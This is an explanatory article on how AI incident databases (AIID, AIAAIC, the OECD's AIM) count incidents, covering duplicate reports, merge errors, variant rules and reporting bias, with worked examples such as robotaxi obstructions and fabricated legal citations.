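# Counting AI incidents: duplicate reports, repeated failures and reporting bias

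## What an AI incident count measures

An AI incident database is a public collection of documented events in which an AI system played a part in harm. Examples include a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, police arresting the wrong person after a mistaken facial recognition match, and a caller using a cloned voice to cheat a parent out of their savings. Three large collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its members on economic and technology policy. Journalists, officials and researchers add up the entries by year and quote the totals as a sign that AI is becoming more dangerous.

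In TIME magazine, for example, Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents in AIID rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, but reports of malicious use of AI, especially for scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. Daniel Atherton, an editor at AIID, told Booth that part of the overall increase reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

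Stanford University's annual AI Index takes its incident series from AIID. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes the series as a chart, with a warning that the totals for past years keep changing. Globaia, quoting the 2026 AI Index, reports fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025.

### Reports, incidents and hazards

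These totals count incidents. An incident is an event, and a report is one document that describes it, such as an article or a court filing. Several reports often describe the same incident. AIID's rulebook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated.

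AIID's editors record harms "alleged" by public sources and do not rule on whether every claim is true, so AIID's total is a count of public allegations, some proven in court and others contested. To decide whether an AI system is "implicated", editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If a company's AI project leaks employee data through ordinary access controls, the event falls outside the database, because the AI was the purpose of the project but had no part in causing the leak.

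A near harm is an event that could easily have caused harm if something outside the system had not intervened. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as a near harm. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard worked as designed. A voice-cloning scam also counts as a near harm if a bank employee stops the customer from sending money and a source documents what happened.

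AIID's editors call a risk of harm that has not yet produced an event an "issue" and keep it separate from incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts an event as an incident only if an AI system's development, use or malfunction led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. The case of the robot that a worker stopped in time is therefore an incident for AIID and a hazard for the OECD.

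The hazard category is also much broader than near misses. One hazard listed in November 2026 by the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) was a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that the country might lose 800,000 jobs to automation over 15 years. The AI Incident Database (AIID) guide would normally exclude such a forecast from its incidents. Anyone comparing the two databases has to remove the hazards from AIM's total first, and even then the definitions do not quite match.

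A variant is a separate incident that involves the same system as one already on record and has similar causes and harms. Whether a repeated failure adds to the total depends partly on the rule for counting variants.

Choosing the word "incident" was a decision about scope. Sean McGregor, who directs the organisation behind AIID, explained at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST that "accidents" and "failures" exclude intended harms, while "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" do not refer to events (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). A count of incidents therefore includes both a fraudster's deliberate use of a working tool and a car's failure to detect a pedestrian.

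### Who keeps the three databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Anyone may submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of those contributors submit passively, sending in articles they happen to read about incidents. The database held about 1,460 incidents in mid-2026, and McGregor's figure of 6,173 reports in May 2026 gives roughly four reports per incident.

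AIID has grown since. In September 2026, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page had the ID number 1697. This slightly overstates the number of incidents in the database, because editors retire an ID number when they merge two records.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 148 new incident numbers for May to July 2026, up from the 109 reported for the previous three months. Some of the new entries came from the editor's own searches rather than from submissions. After seeing reports about faked election videos in Kosovo, Atherton read the local press more closely and then worked backwards in time, which produced a cluster of Kosovo incidents. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place. Similarly, the rise from 109 to 148 does not necessarily mean that harm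 became more frequent.

AIAAIC also relies on people. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on systems for reporting AI flaws, describes it as the work of independent researchers, with a public submission form. According to a comparison of the main repositories in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), AIAAIC's curators gather incidents and "controversies" from public sources and cover algorithms and automation as well as AI. The best recent evidence of its size is indirect. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled all three databases in early September 2026, merged records of the same event, and found 2,872 incidents in AIID and AIAAIC combined. AIID can account for at most about 1,700 of those, so AIAAIC must hold more than a thousand incidents that AIID lacks.

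AIM selects its entries automatically, without human curators. A commercial news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that seem to cover the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD acknowledges that the incidents and hazards AIM records are probably only a subset of those worldwide.

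It is nevertheless by far the largest of the three. In mid-2026 Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it, 14,530 entries in all. The OECD displayed about 17,629 entries when the newest dated from 14 September 2026, and about 18,935 when the newest dated from 10 November. That is growth of some 23 entries a day. (The OECD's methodology page gives two figures for the daily intake, around 10 and an average of 30, so the observed pace falls between them.)

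AIM's mid-2026 incident total was more than six times AIID's, but this does not necessarily mean that the OECD had found six times as much harm. Allmendinger and colleagues screened AIM's entries for harm that had occurred and that an AI system had contributed to. They then merged entries about the same event, and moved those that AIID or AIAAIC already covered into the matching incident. AIM displayed more than 17,000 entries at about that time, and 6,129 separate incidents remained after these steps.

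### Four factors behind a total

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes at least three things: how widely people use AI systems, how often a given amount of use causes harm, and how readily harm gets reported. Duplicate records add a fourth. Together they give an identity:

*recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability × records per recorded incident*

Exposure is the amount of use or contact that could lead to harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, and it is usually what people mean when they ask whether a technology is becoming more dangerous. Exposure multiplied by the harm rate gives the number of harms that actually happen.

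Reporting probability is the chance that a given database includes a harm that occurred. For a harm to be included, someone must notice it, recognise that AI was involved and report it, and an editor or a program must accept the report. The probability differs between databases and kinds of harm, and nobody observes it directly.

Records per recorded incident is the average number of entries per captured event. It equals 1 in a perfectly kept database. Missed merges push it above 1 by leaving two entries for one event, and wrong merges push it below 1 by combining two different events into one entry.

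To see how the factors combine, suppose that one kind of AI system goes from a million uses to three million in a year, while its makers cut the harm rate by 40%. Journalists also become more interested in the subject, and the database's editors fall a little behind with merging duplicates.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,000,000 uses | 3,000,000 uses | × 3 |
| Harm rate | 1 per 1,000 uses | 0.6 per 1,000 uses | × 0.6 |
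| Harms that occur | 1,000 | 1,800 | × 1.8 |
| Reporting probability | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Harms that reach the database | 20 | 54 | × 2.7 |
| Records per recorded incident | 1 | 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Recorded count | 20 | about 65 | × 3.24 |

Over the two years, the system's incident count more than triples, the number of people harmed rises by 80% (if each harm has one victim), and the risk of harm per use falls by 40%.

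Someone who sees only the totals of 20 and 65 cannot recover any of this. A system with no growth in use, no change in reporting and no duplicates would produce the same totals if its harm rate had risen from 1 to 3.24 per 1,000 uses. The AIID figures in TIME are ambiguous in the same way. If use had doubled and the probability of reporting had risen by one eighth, the count would have risen 2.25-fold from 2022 to 2024 with each use exactly as risky as before. Use could also plausibly grow while becoming safer. McGregor gave the example of autonomous cars, which companies are deploying more widely while they get safer per mile.

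The identity assumes that each harm is a separate incident, but some incidents in real records contain thousands of harms. AIID has a single entry, number 1585, for the reported wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users by the chat platform Discord's automated moderation. An analyst can count that as one event, but then the harm rate must mean events per unit of use. Or the analyst can count each banned user, which requires a separate harm count for every entry. Mengesha and colleagues use the second method and assign each matching entry an estimated range of harms. Either method works if the analyst uses it throughout.

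The other complication is that a database-wide total adds up many products of this kind, one each for robotaxis, deepfake scams, chatbots and so on. These have no common unit of exposure, since miles can't be added to conversations. The mix of incidents also changes over time. According to Booth, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often before 2023, but incidents linked to deepfake video have since outnumbered all three combined. The identity is therefore most useful for one kind of harm, in one database, over a stated period.

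### Who uses the totals

The OECD built AIM to supply evidence for AI policy and names policymakers as its first audience. Policymakers need to know both the number of harms that occur, which helps them decide how much money and staff a problem deserves, and the harm rate, which helps them judge whether existing safeguards work. In early 2026, Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 AI risk and safety professionals from government, industry and research, who consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe. In a follow-up survey of 44 people, 90% said such estimates were needed or greatly needed. The true share among professionals at large may be lower, because 29 of the 44 had already taken part in the project's consultations.

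Researchers are often more interested in the individual records than in the total. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate every AIID incident for 13 types of harm, and its makers caution that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that trends in it are only indicative. Allmendinger and colleagues used their pooled incidents to test company disclosures. Among the 1,901 incidents they could match to stock-market filings from before and after the event, half involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. Such a study does not need a complete count, but its percentages can still be skewed if some kinds of harm are more likely than others to be recorded in the databases.

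Insurers want to know how often losses will occur and how large they will be, and a count of news stories measures neither. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to insure autonomous AI agents, takes harm categories and evidence of reporting bias from incident databases but does not use the databases to estimate claim frequencies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) includes AIID's generative and frontier AI incidents in an index of AI risk and describes them as "a known floor on actual incident counts". That description is fair for the number of incidents at a given time, since the 65 records in the example above, even with duplicates, are far fewer than the 1,800 harms. But the count can rise because reporting improved, and an insurer who treated the change from 20 to 65 as a tripling of risk would charge too much for a product that had become safer to use.

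Forecasters use the same series to look for a trend. In his talk, McGregor distinguished forecasting from hindcasting (reconstructing the past) and nowcasting (estimating the present from incomplete reports). He judged nowcasting possible but very hard. A forecaster who only has to predict next year's AIID total can extrapolate the combined effect of all four factors, including editors' search habits, but one who wants to predict harm has to separate them.

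## Deciding whether two reports describe the same event

Editors must decide whether each article that reaches an incident database describes a new event or one already on record. A mistake either leaves one event recorded twice (a missed merge) or combines two events into one record (a wrong merge). Version 2 of Atherton and McGregor's guide, from October 2026, sets out the order in which AIID's editors should work.

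### The editor's sequence

The editor first saves the source as a report, with its own title, author and publication date, and then looks for the incident it belongs to. The source's headline does not determine where the incident begins and ends.

| Step | What the editor compares | Decision | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Names, places, systems, court cases and distinctive phrases, against existing records | Pick out possible matches | None |
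| 2. Same event? | What happened, to whom, where and when | Attach the report to the existing record | None |
| 3. Variant? | The system, causes and harms of two distinct events | Consider listing it as a variant | Depends on the variant rule |
| 4. New incident? | Differences in actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm | Create a record, with a link to related ones if useful | +1 |
| 5. No event? | Whether the source describes any specific harm or near harm | File an issue or leave it out | None |

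Suppose AIID already has a record of a robotaxi blocking an ambulance on Monday. A second newspaper's account of that event belongs on the same record. If another car from the same fleet blocks a different ambulance on Friday, the editor considers whether it is a variant, which has a separate three-part test. A delivery robot knocking over a paramedic is classified as a new incident, and an article warning that robotaxis might delay fire engines is classified as an issue.

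The search for an earlier record deserves the most care, because an editor who misses that record won't compare the two events and will count the same one twice. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to try alternate spellings and to check the pages for each company or person involved, as well as the incident list. They warn that a downloaded copy of the database can lag behind the live site, so anyone who searches a copy has to check the live site just before creating a record.

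At the second step, a report that adds new details about a recorded event still counts as a report of that event. Later articles often add victims or correct the first figures. The editor attaches these articles to the existing record and rewrites its description only if the essential event, the harm or the AI's role has changed. An editor who can't tell whether two events are the same should keep the report and ask for a review. Editors may depart from these default rules if they briefly note why.

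### Lawsuits, recalls and investigations

A serious incident can stay in the news for years as victims sue, regulators open inquiries and the manufacturer recalls the product. Atherton and McGregor treat these developments as later stages of the original event. In their example, a local report describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, and a regulator later issues a notice that it is investigating. The editor attaches the notice to the existing record, either as another report or as an "incident response", AIID's term for a concrete action taken because of an incident. Fines, refunds and software fixes are also incident responses.

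Treating lawsuits and recalls as part of the incident that led to them keeps the count tied to harm. Suppose ten robotaxi collisions lead to four lawsuits and one recall. Counting only the collisions gives 10, while counting each lawsuit and recall as well gives 15. If the following year also had ten collisions and one recall but eight lawsuits, the second count would rise to 19 although the roads were no more dangerous.

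A legal document can still lead to a new record when it is the first evidence of a harm. A recall notice may describe crashes that no newspaper covered, and a class action may reveal that a company's algorithm has been rejecting applicants for years. The editor then records the crashes or rejections and cites the recall or lawsuit as the source.

Sources sometimes don't give enough detail to separate one event from another. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in investigations that group similar car accidents together. Its example is Incident 711 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose title refers to a new federal probe into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. The record preserves information that would otherwise be lost, but it counts all those accidents as one incident.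 If any of them also has its own record, AIID has counted it twice.

In a real case much like the guide's example, a Waymo robotaxi stopped across a street in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026 and briefly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) appeared the next day. Local broadcasters then covered a council member's call for a meeting, Waymo's decision not to attend, and a statement by officials that as many as five Waymos had blocked first responders. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1543* (2026) groups all four articles in one record. An editor could have argued for up to five records, one for each car, but the cars obstructed the same emergency response. The editor also had hindsight, because the record dates from 18 June, when the whole story was already public.

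AIM's software, which processes news as it arrives, divided the same coverage differently. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings* (2026) makes a wrong merge by combining the obstruction with a separate event in which someone shot at another Waymo. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), prompted eight weeks later by the row over the meeting, is a missed merge because it records the obstruction a second time. If the shooting counts as an AI incident, the two mistakes cancel out and the total is correct, with two records for two events. It probably doesn't count under AIID's test, because the car was the target and its software did nothing to cause the damage. In that case, one incident has two records.

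Later reports can also reduce the harm attributed to an AI system. In August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department reported that two driverless taxis run by the company Cruise had blocked an ambulance carrying a man who later died. City officials later said that the delay had not contributed to his death, and that a bus with a human driver had struck him. AIID's editors kept the record (AI Incident Database, *Incident 563*) and changed its title to say that later reports cleared Cruise. The title of AIM's entry, the OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023), still attributes the death partly to the robotaxis. Both databases count one incident, but anyone adding up deaths from these titles would get none from AIID and one from AIM. When new evidence shows that the AI system played no part in an event, Atherton and McGregor allow editors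 to reclassify or remove the record, which lowers the incident count.

### Harms with no clear start or end

The sequence works best for events that happen at one time and place. Paeth and colleagues collected the cases where it was hardest to apply, and their best-known example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often over a small mistake such as a missing signature, and demanded that they repay large sums all at once. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the authority used a self-learning model to select applications for investigation, and how the model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality.

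An incident's start date can be hard to determine, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Amnesty dates the benefit scheme to 2005, the risk model to 2013 and the public scandal to 2018. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 101* and dates it 1 September 2018. One of the six reports filed there, Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022), describes a mother whose life changed when she received a letter from the tax authority in 2012. If Amnesty's date for the model is right, her troubles began before the model was introduced. Paeth and colleagues consider it unclear when the harmful algorithmic parts entered the process.

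The end is also hard to date. Child protection services took children from some of the families into care, and the state is still paying compensation. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), a foundation handling claims for additional damages was settling about 300 a month in September 2026. It would need to settle at least 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027, the government's target.

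The Dutch benefits scandal can defensibly be counted as one incident, since it involved one authority, one policy and one system. The OECD's definition permits this because it allows a "series of events" to be one incident. The scandal can also be counted as one incident per family, because each family suffered its own harm at its own time. The Irish Times' *Dutch scandal over families wrongly accused of benefit fraud deepens* puts the number of families affected between 2013 and 2019 at about 26,000. Counted this way, the scandal would outnumber all other incidents in AIID by about fifteen to one.

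No one has a firm figure for the number of families either. The Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), records that 69,577 parents had applied for redress by the end of 2025 and that officials had recognised 43,753 as victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found at least 20,000 of those compensated were not really victims, which would leave fewer than 24,000. The ministry replied that it could draw no sound conclusion without reassessing every file, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Amnesty adds that the discriminatory practices it studied did not cause all of the harm, so even the lowest of these figures may overstate how many families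 the algorithm harmed.

A single record with a separate harm count, given as a range, seems the better choice here. It keeps a dispute over compensation files from changing the incident total by 20,000, and users can still see that the harm was very large. The drawback is that the incident total alone gives the scandal the same weight as a single blocked ambulance.

### Continuing campaigns

Disinformation campaigns pose a similar problem, and the harm may still be under way while editors write the record. Paeth and colleagues discuss Incident 585, on Kremlin-linked entities that allegedly used generative AI to spread disinformation in Latin America, and Incident 602, on Russian campaigns to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Each covers many smaller events. Incident 755 concerns a single deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, which received enough coverage to support a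 separate record.

These are three incidents if each separately documented target is counted on its own, or one if they are treated as parts of a single Russian effort. Atherton and McGregor allow a single record when the sources describe one bounded operation with common actors, infrastructure and objectives, and prefer separate records when operators, targets or periods differ materially. Counting one incident therefore needs stronger evidence, because it requires showing that the same people were behind all three. Under the guide's rules, an account's language, origin or usual themes do not establish state control. Three is the safer count unless there is better evidence of a common operator.

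News coverage also affects whether editors count one incident or several. Paeth and colleagues note that news stories often combine separate incidents into a larger narrative and leave out the details an editor would need to tell them apart. As a result, two equally active campaigns can produce very different counts if reporters investigate one video by video and describe the other in general terms.

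### Harms visible only in aggregate

Sometimes nobody can identify a specific person who was harmed. Incident 348 is a report that YouTube's recommendation system disproportionately showed election fraud content to users who already doubted an election's result. It is unclear whether the recommendations harmed any individual viewer. The alleged harm is to society, through more polarised politics, and researchers can detect it only by comparing many users.

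An editor could count the recommendation system's operation during the election as one incident, or require an identifiable event and so count no incidents and file an issue instead. Paeth and colleagues report that AIID indexed such cases as incidents, while conceding that they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. In the stricter 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor want editors to ask whether a source describes a bounded deployment with traceable decisions or transactions, and to treat a statistical disparity alone as an issue until someone identifies the incidents behind it.

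The stricter rule may create a small break in AIID's series. The guide applies by default to new records and to old ones that editors are actively revising, so Incident 348 can remain an incident while a similar study submitted today might be classified as an issue. The change would make the number of societal harms appear to fall even as recommendation systems reach more people.

### A campaign and an event inside it

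Atherton and McGregor allow a campaign and an event within it to have separate records if the campaign is a bounded episode and the event has a date, victim, place, mechanism, consequence or response that is useful on its own. The same article may support both records, and the editor links them as related incidents. Editors should not create a record for every post, image or target.

Suppose a gang runs deepfake investment adverts from January to June and cheats 500 victims out of €10 million. One victim, a charity, loses €400,000 on 12 March, and its case leads a bank to change its payment rules. The campaign's description should be a paragraph of about 500 characters, without a long list of victims, so it would probably not mention the charity. A separate record of the charity's loss lets someone who studies fraud against charities find the case and the bank's response.

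Adding up the two records, however, gives two incidents, 501 victims and €10.4 million in losses, when there was one campaign with 500 victims and €10 million in losses. The safest way to total the harm is to leave out the charity's record. Leaving out the campaign's record instead would also remove the double count, but would lose the other 499 victims.

This correction is hard to automate because AIID's editors also use the related-incident link for events that merely share an actor, a mechanism or a lawsuit, so the link doesn't show whether one record contains the other. An editor may explain in a note why both were kept, but someone has to read it. A "part of" link would let users drop the smaller record automatically before adding up the rest. Until AIID has one, keeping both records helps people who search the database but can cause double counting when people add up its records.

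### Five reports on one event

The following invented case runs for almost a year, from the first article to the final record.

| Date | Report | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | A local paper reports that on 2 March guards at a supermarket in Eastholm detained a shopper after facial recognition matched her to a banned customer | Create a record | The search finds nothing, and the guards would not have stopped her without the match |
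| 11 March | A national broadcaster adds that the guards also held her ten-year-old daughter; the chain blames a guard's judgement | Attach, and add the daughter to the harmed parties | Same shop, day and shopper; the guard acted on the system's alert |
| 20 June | The shopper sues the chain and the supplier of the software, which no earlier source had named | Attach, and name the supplier as alleged developer | The lawsuit concerns the same detention |
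| 9 October | A regulator finds that the match was false and fines the chain; its decision also describes a wrongful detention at another branch on 17 August | Attach to the March record as a response, and start the sequence again for August | The fine is a consequence of the March event; the August detention has its own date, place and victim |
| 27 February | A magazine feature on shoppers accused by software tells the woman's story, with her first name only and no mention of the chain | Attach | The town and the daughter's age match; the wider trend is not an event |

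The final record has five reports and adds one incident to the total. Its title could read "Supermarket Facial Recognition System Falsely Matched Shopper in Eastholm, Leading Guards to Detain Her and Her Daughter". The editor can leave out "allegedly" because a regulator formally found the match false. The incident date is 2 March, the day of the detention.

An editor who created a record for every source would have counted five incidents. The magazine feature is the duplicate an editor would be most likely to miss, because a search for the chain or the shopper's surname would find no match and only smaller details connect it to the earlier articles. If the editor only attached the regulator's decision to the March record, the count would overlook the August detention, which should be recorded as either a variant or a second incident. If the regulator had found that the system never raised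 an alert and that the guard had recognised the shopper from a printed photograph, the editor would have had to withdraw the record and reduce the total by one.

### Signs of a badly drawn boundary

Someone who uses the data can often find these mistakes without rereading every source:

- The description joins two events with a phrase such as "in a separate incident", as AIM's first record on Austin does.
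- The title covers several cities or a general run of failures. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Cause Emergency Disruptions and Traffic Chaos* (2026) combines passengers who fell asleep, medical emergencies, accidents and traffic jams in Miami, San Francisco and elsewhere. This is a composite narrative, an article about several cases that the database has recorded as one event. Any of those cases that also has its own record counts twice.
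- The title names a probe, lawsuit or recall instead of a harm. The record may repeat an earlier one, or may stand for many events that nobody has separated.
- Two records share a date, a place and a victim, or rest on the same article, with no note to explain why both exist.
- The reports on one record disagree about where the event happened or who the victim was. Disagreement over the number of victims is normal in early coverage, but two different streets usually mean two different events.
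- New harms keep arriving on an old record years later, with new operators or a new version of the system.
- Deleting the record would remove no harm from the database, because other records already cover everything in it. It is then either a duplicate or an event inside a recorded campaign, and a user who wants a total should leave it out.

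## When a repeated failure counts as a new incident

A single AI system can make the same mistake thousands of times, because all its users rely on the same software. An editor who has established that two reports describe separate events must still decide whether the later event needs its own record. McGregor, Paeth and Lam raised this problem in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), when AIID held a little over 300 incidents. Each new record takes time to create, investigate and classify, so editors who had to add one for every repetition of a known failure would never catch up.

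Their example was facial recognition at checkpoints. AIID had received at least nine reports about systems that Israeli security forces used on Palestinians, but the editors had not created an incident because they knew of nobody the systems had misidentified. The first known case would become an incident that included the earlier reports. If the system misidentified 3,000 more people over the following year and every case came to light, the editors could create 3,000 more records, about ten times as many as the whole database held when the example was written, or find a way to group them.

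### The variant rule

McGregor and colleagues proposed grouping such cases as variants, which they defined as incidents that have the same causes as a known incident, produce similar harms and involve the same AI system. Each further misidentification at the checkpoint would be a variant, since the system, its goals, its technical failings, the harm and the harmed population would all be the same.

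A variant shares another incident's record, which makes it hard to cite. The proposal therefore included an identifier of the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. The namespace identifies the organisation that assigns the numbers, such as AIID or a future national database. For example, AIID:2000.57 would be variant 57 of AIID's incident 2000. The number 2000 alone would still refer to the original incident, so existing citations would remain valid.

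Generative AI made the matter more urgent. Nine days after the release of ChatGPT, when the AI Incident Database had slightly over 400 incidents, McGregor and colleagues wrote in a blog post that they expected the curve of recorded incidents "to soon become vertical". They planned to collect harmful outputs as variants, together with the inputs that had produced them, so that developers could test new systems on the same material. In mid-November 2026 the newest incident number on the database's home page was 1828, an average of roughly 360 new numbers a year. The rise is steep but far from vertical, and a database whose editors review every record probably can't grow that fast, however often AI systems fail.

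Atherton and McGregor's 2026 guide still requires the system to be the same, but now words the test for causes and harms as "substantially similar". This is looser than the 2022 definition on causes and, if anything, slightly stricter on harms. The looser test for causes suits the available evidence, because an editor who insisted on identical causes could rarely confirm a variant. Paeth and colleagues point out that two crashes of the same model of autonomous vehicle can have different causes, such as braking unexpectedly on a highway and misreading a stop sign, but that reports often lack the technical details needed to identify them.

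Atherton and McGregor also allow two exceptions. If nobody knows which system was involved in one of the events, they usually prefer to link the two records as related incidents, so both count toward the total. Editors may also create a full incident when folding an event into an earlier record would hide distinct actors, places, institutional responses or historical significance. This gives editors a lot of freedom, since almost every event has its own actors and place. For example, if a robotaxi blocked a second ambulance in another city and that city's council suspended the service, an editor could justify a separate record.

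In March 2026, two delivery robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart. Atherton lists the crashes as two incidents. The variant test required separate entries because the robots belonged to different companies. Atherton also lists two incidents in which scammers used AI-generated pictures of a missing dog to ask a Florida household for vet's fees. Neither title names the image generator, so an editor could not have shown that the same system was used in both.

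By contrast, AIID has a single record, number 1824, for a Taiwanese romance scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Each decision is defensible, but the two Florida households count twice as much in the incident total as the 20,000 people in Taiwan.

### How many variants AIID holds

According to AIID's incident pages, editors group a variant under the first reported incident instead of listing it separately. The published totals are counts of incident numbers, so they exclude variants. Neither the home page nor Atherton's roundup gives a figure for variants.

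Individual pages suggest that the variants feature has seen little use. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 464* describes how ChatGPT invented references when users asked for sources, a failure that users must have encountered many times since. In August 2026 the page displayed one variant, a piece of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text dated 1 January 2000, which someone had evidently entered to test the form. Another page, about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely accused of murdering two of his children, seems to have no variants. Two pages can't establish a total for the whole database. But one would expect to find variants on Incident 464 if editors used them regularly, so adding variants to AIID's published totals would probably make little difference.

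It also makes sense to keep variants out of those totals, because AIID requires a published source for an ordinary incident but lets anyone submit a variant that nobody has reported elsewhere. A total that included both would mix events described by a journalist or court with events known only from a form on AIID's website.

In practice, editors often create full records for repeated failures. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has separate incidents for several teenagers who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, including a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon whose parents are suing OpenAI. These cases involve the same product, similar alleged causes and the same harm, and a strict editor might have called the later ones variants. Combining them would have hidden separate deaths and lawsuits, which the exception for distinct actors is meant to prevent. As a result, AIID's total includes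 both new kinds of failure and the repeats that someone thought important enough to record.

### Records that stand for thousands of harms

Even if all editors applied the variant rule the same way, two records could cover very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues encountered this problem when they studied conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They wanted to count the conversations in which the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. A language model searched AIID for matching records and estimated a harm count for each.

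The model found two matches for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. Of those twelve, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests that elicited harmful responses from chatbots, and three were composite narratives. The researchers ran a similar search on AIM, then removed the composite narratives and duplicates by hand.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
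|---|---|---|---|
| AIID: matching records | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| AIID: individual cases only | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| AIID: harm count of all matching records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | × 5,000 to × 55,000 |
| AIM: matching records | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| AIM: individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| AIM: harm count after cleaning | 1 | 4 | × 4 |

Two composite records account for almost all of the very large increase in AIID's harm count. One is based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. The OpenAI figure is a doubtful measure of harm because it covers people who were at risk when they talked to the chatbot, many of whom may have received a good answer.

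The number of individual cases tripled in both databases, but there were so few that the agreement could easily be a coincidence. Mengesha and colleagues' separate estimate, built from usage data, grew by a factor of about 1.7.

Atherton and McGregor's current guide would prevent much of the problem because it normally excludes aggregate claims and failures that stay inside a test. Under the guide, only the six individual cases from 2025 would clearly qualify as incidents. But older composite records remain in the data, so anyone who adds up harm counts should give the total with and without them.

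### Fabricated citations in court filings

Language models sometimes invent court decisions that look real, and lawyers sometimes submit them to a judge without checking. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 541*, from 2023, lawyers in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a fabricated citation becomes an incident when it enters a consequential legal process, such as a filing or advice that a client relies on. If a lawyer catches it in a private draft, it is normally only a product error or an issue.

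Atherton's list of new incidents for May to July 2026 includes eleven court cases of this kind. Ten concern filings, and in the other an Indian tribunal reportedly relied on invented precedents in its ruling. Each case has a separate record, although the record on Britain's Crown Prosecution Service covers two extradition appeals.

Only three of the eleven titles name the AI tool: Claude Console, Westlaw CoCounsel and ChatGPT. These are different systems, so none of the three cases can be a variant of another. The ChatGPT case, a lawsuit against Frontier Airlines, could be a variant of the Avianca case. But OpenAI has repeatedly replaced the model behind ChatGPT, and Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name. An editor therefore has to decide whether "the same system" means the same product or the same model.

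If the titles reflect everything the sources disclose, the test can't be applied to the other eight. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to infer a developer from market share, so editors can't assume that most of those lawyers used ChatGPT because it is so popular. If all eight did use it, and editors folded every ChatGPT case into the Avianca record, the eleven cases would add only two incidents to the total. If none of the eight used ChatGPT and each used a different tool, the eleven cases would add ten. The number of incidents would depend largely on what the lawyers chose to reveal about their software.

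AIM's software has instead covered several real cases of fabricated citations in one record. That record, the OECD's *Generative AI Hallucinations Undermine Legal Proceedings* (2024), is a composite narrative based on an article about the problem in general.

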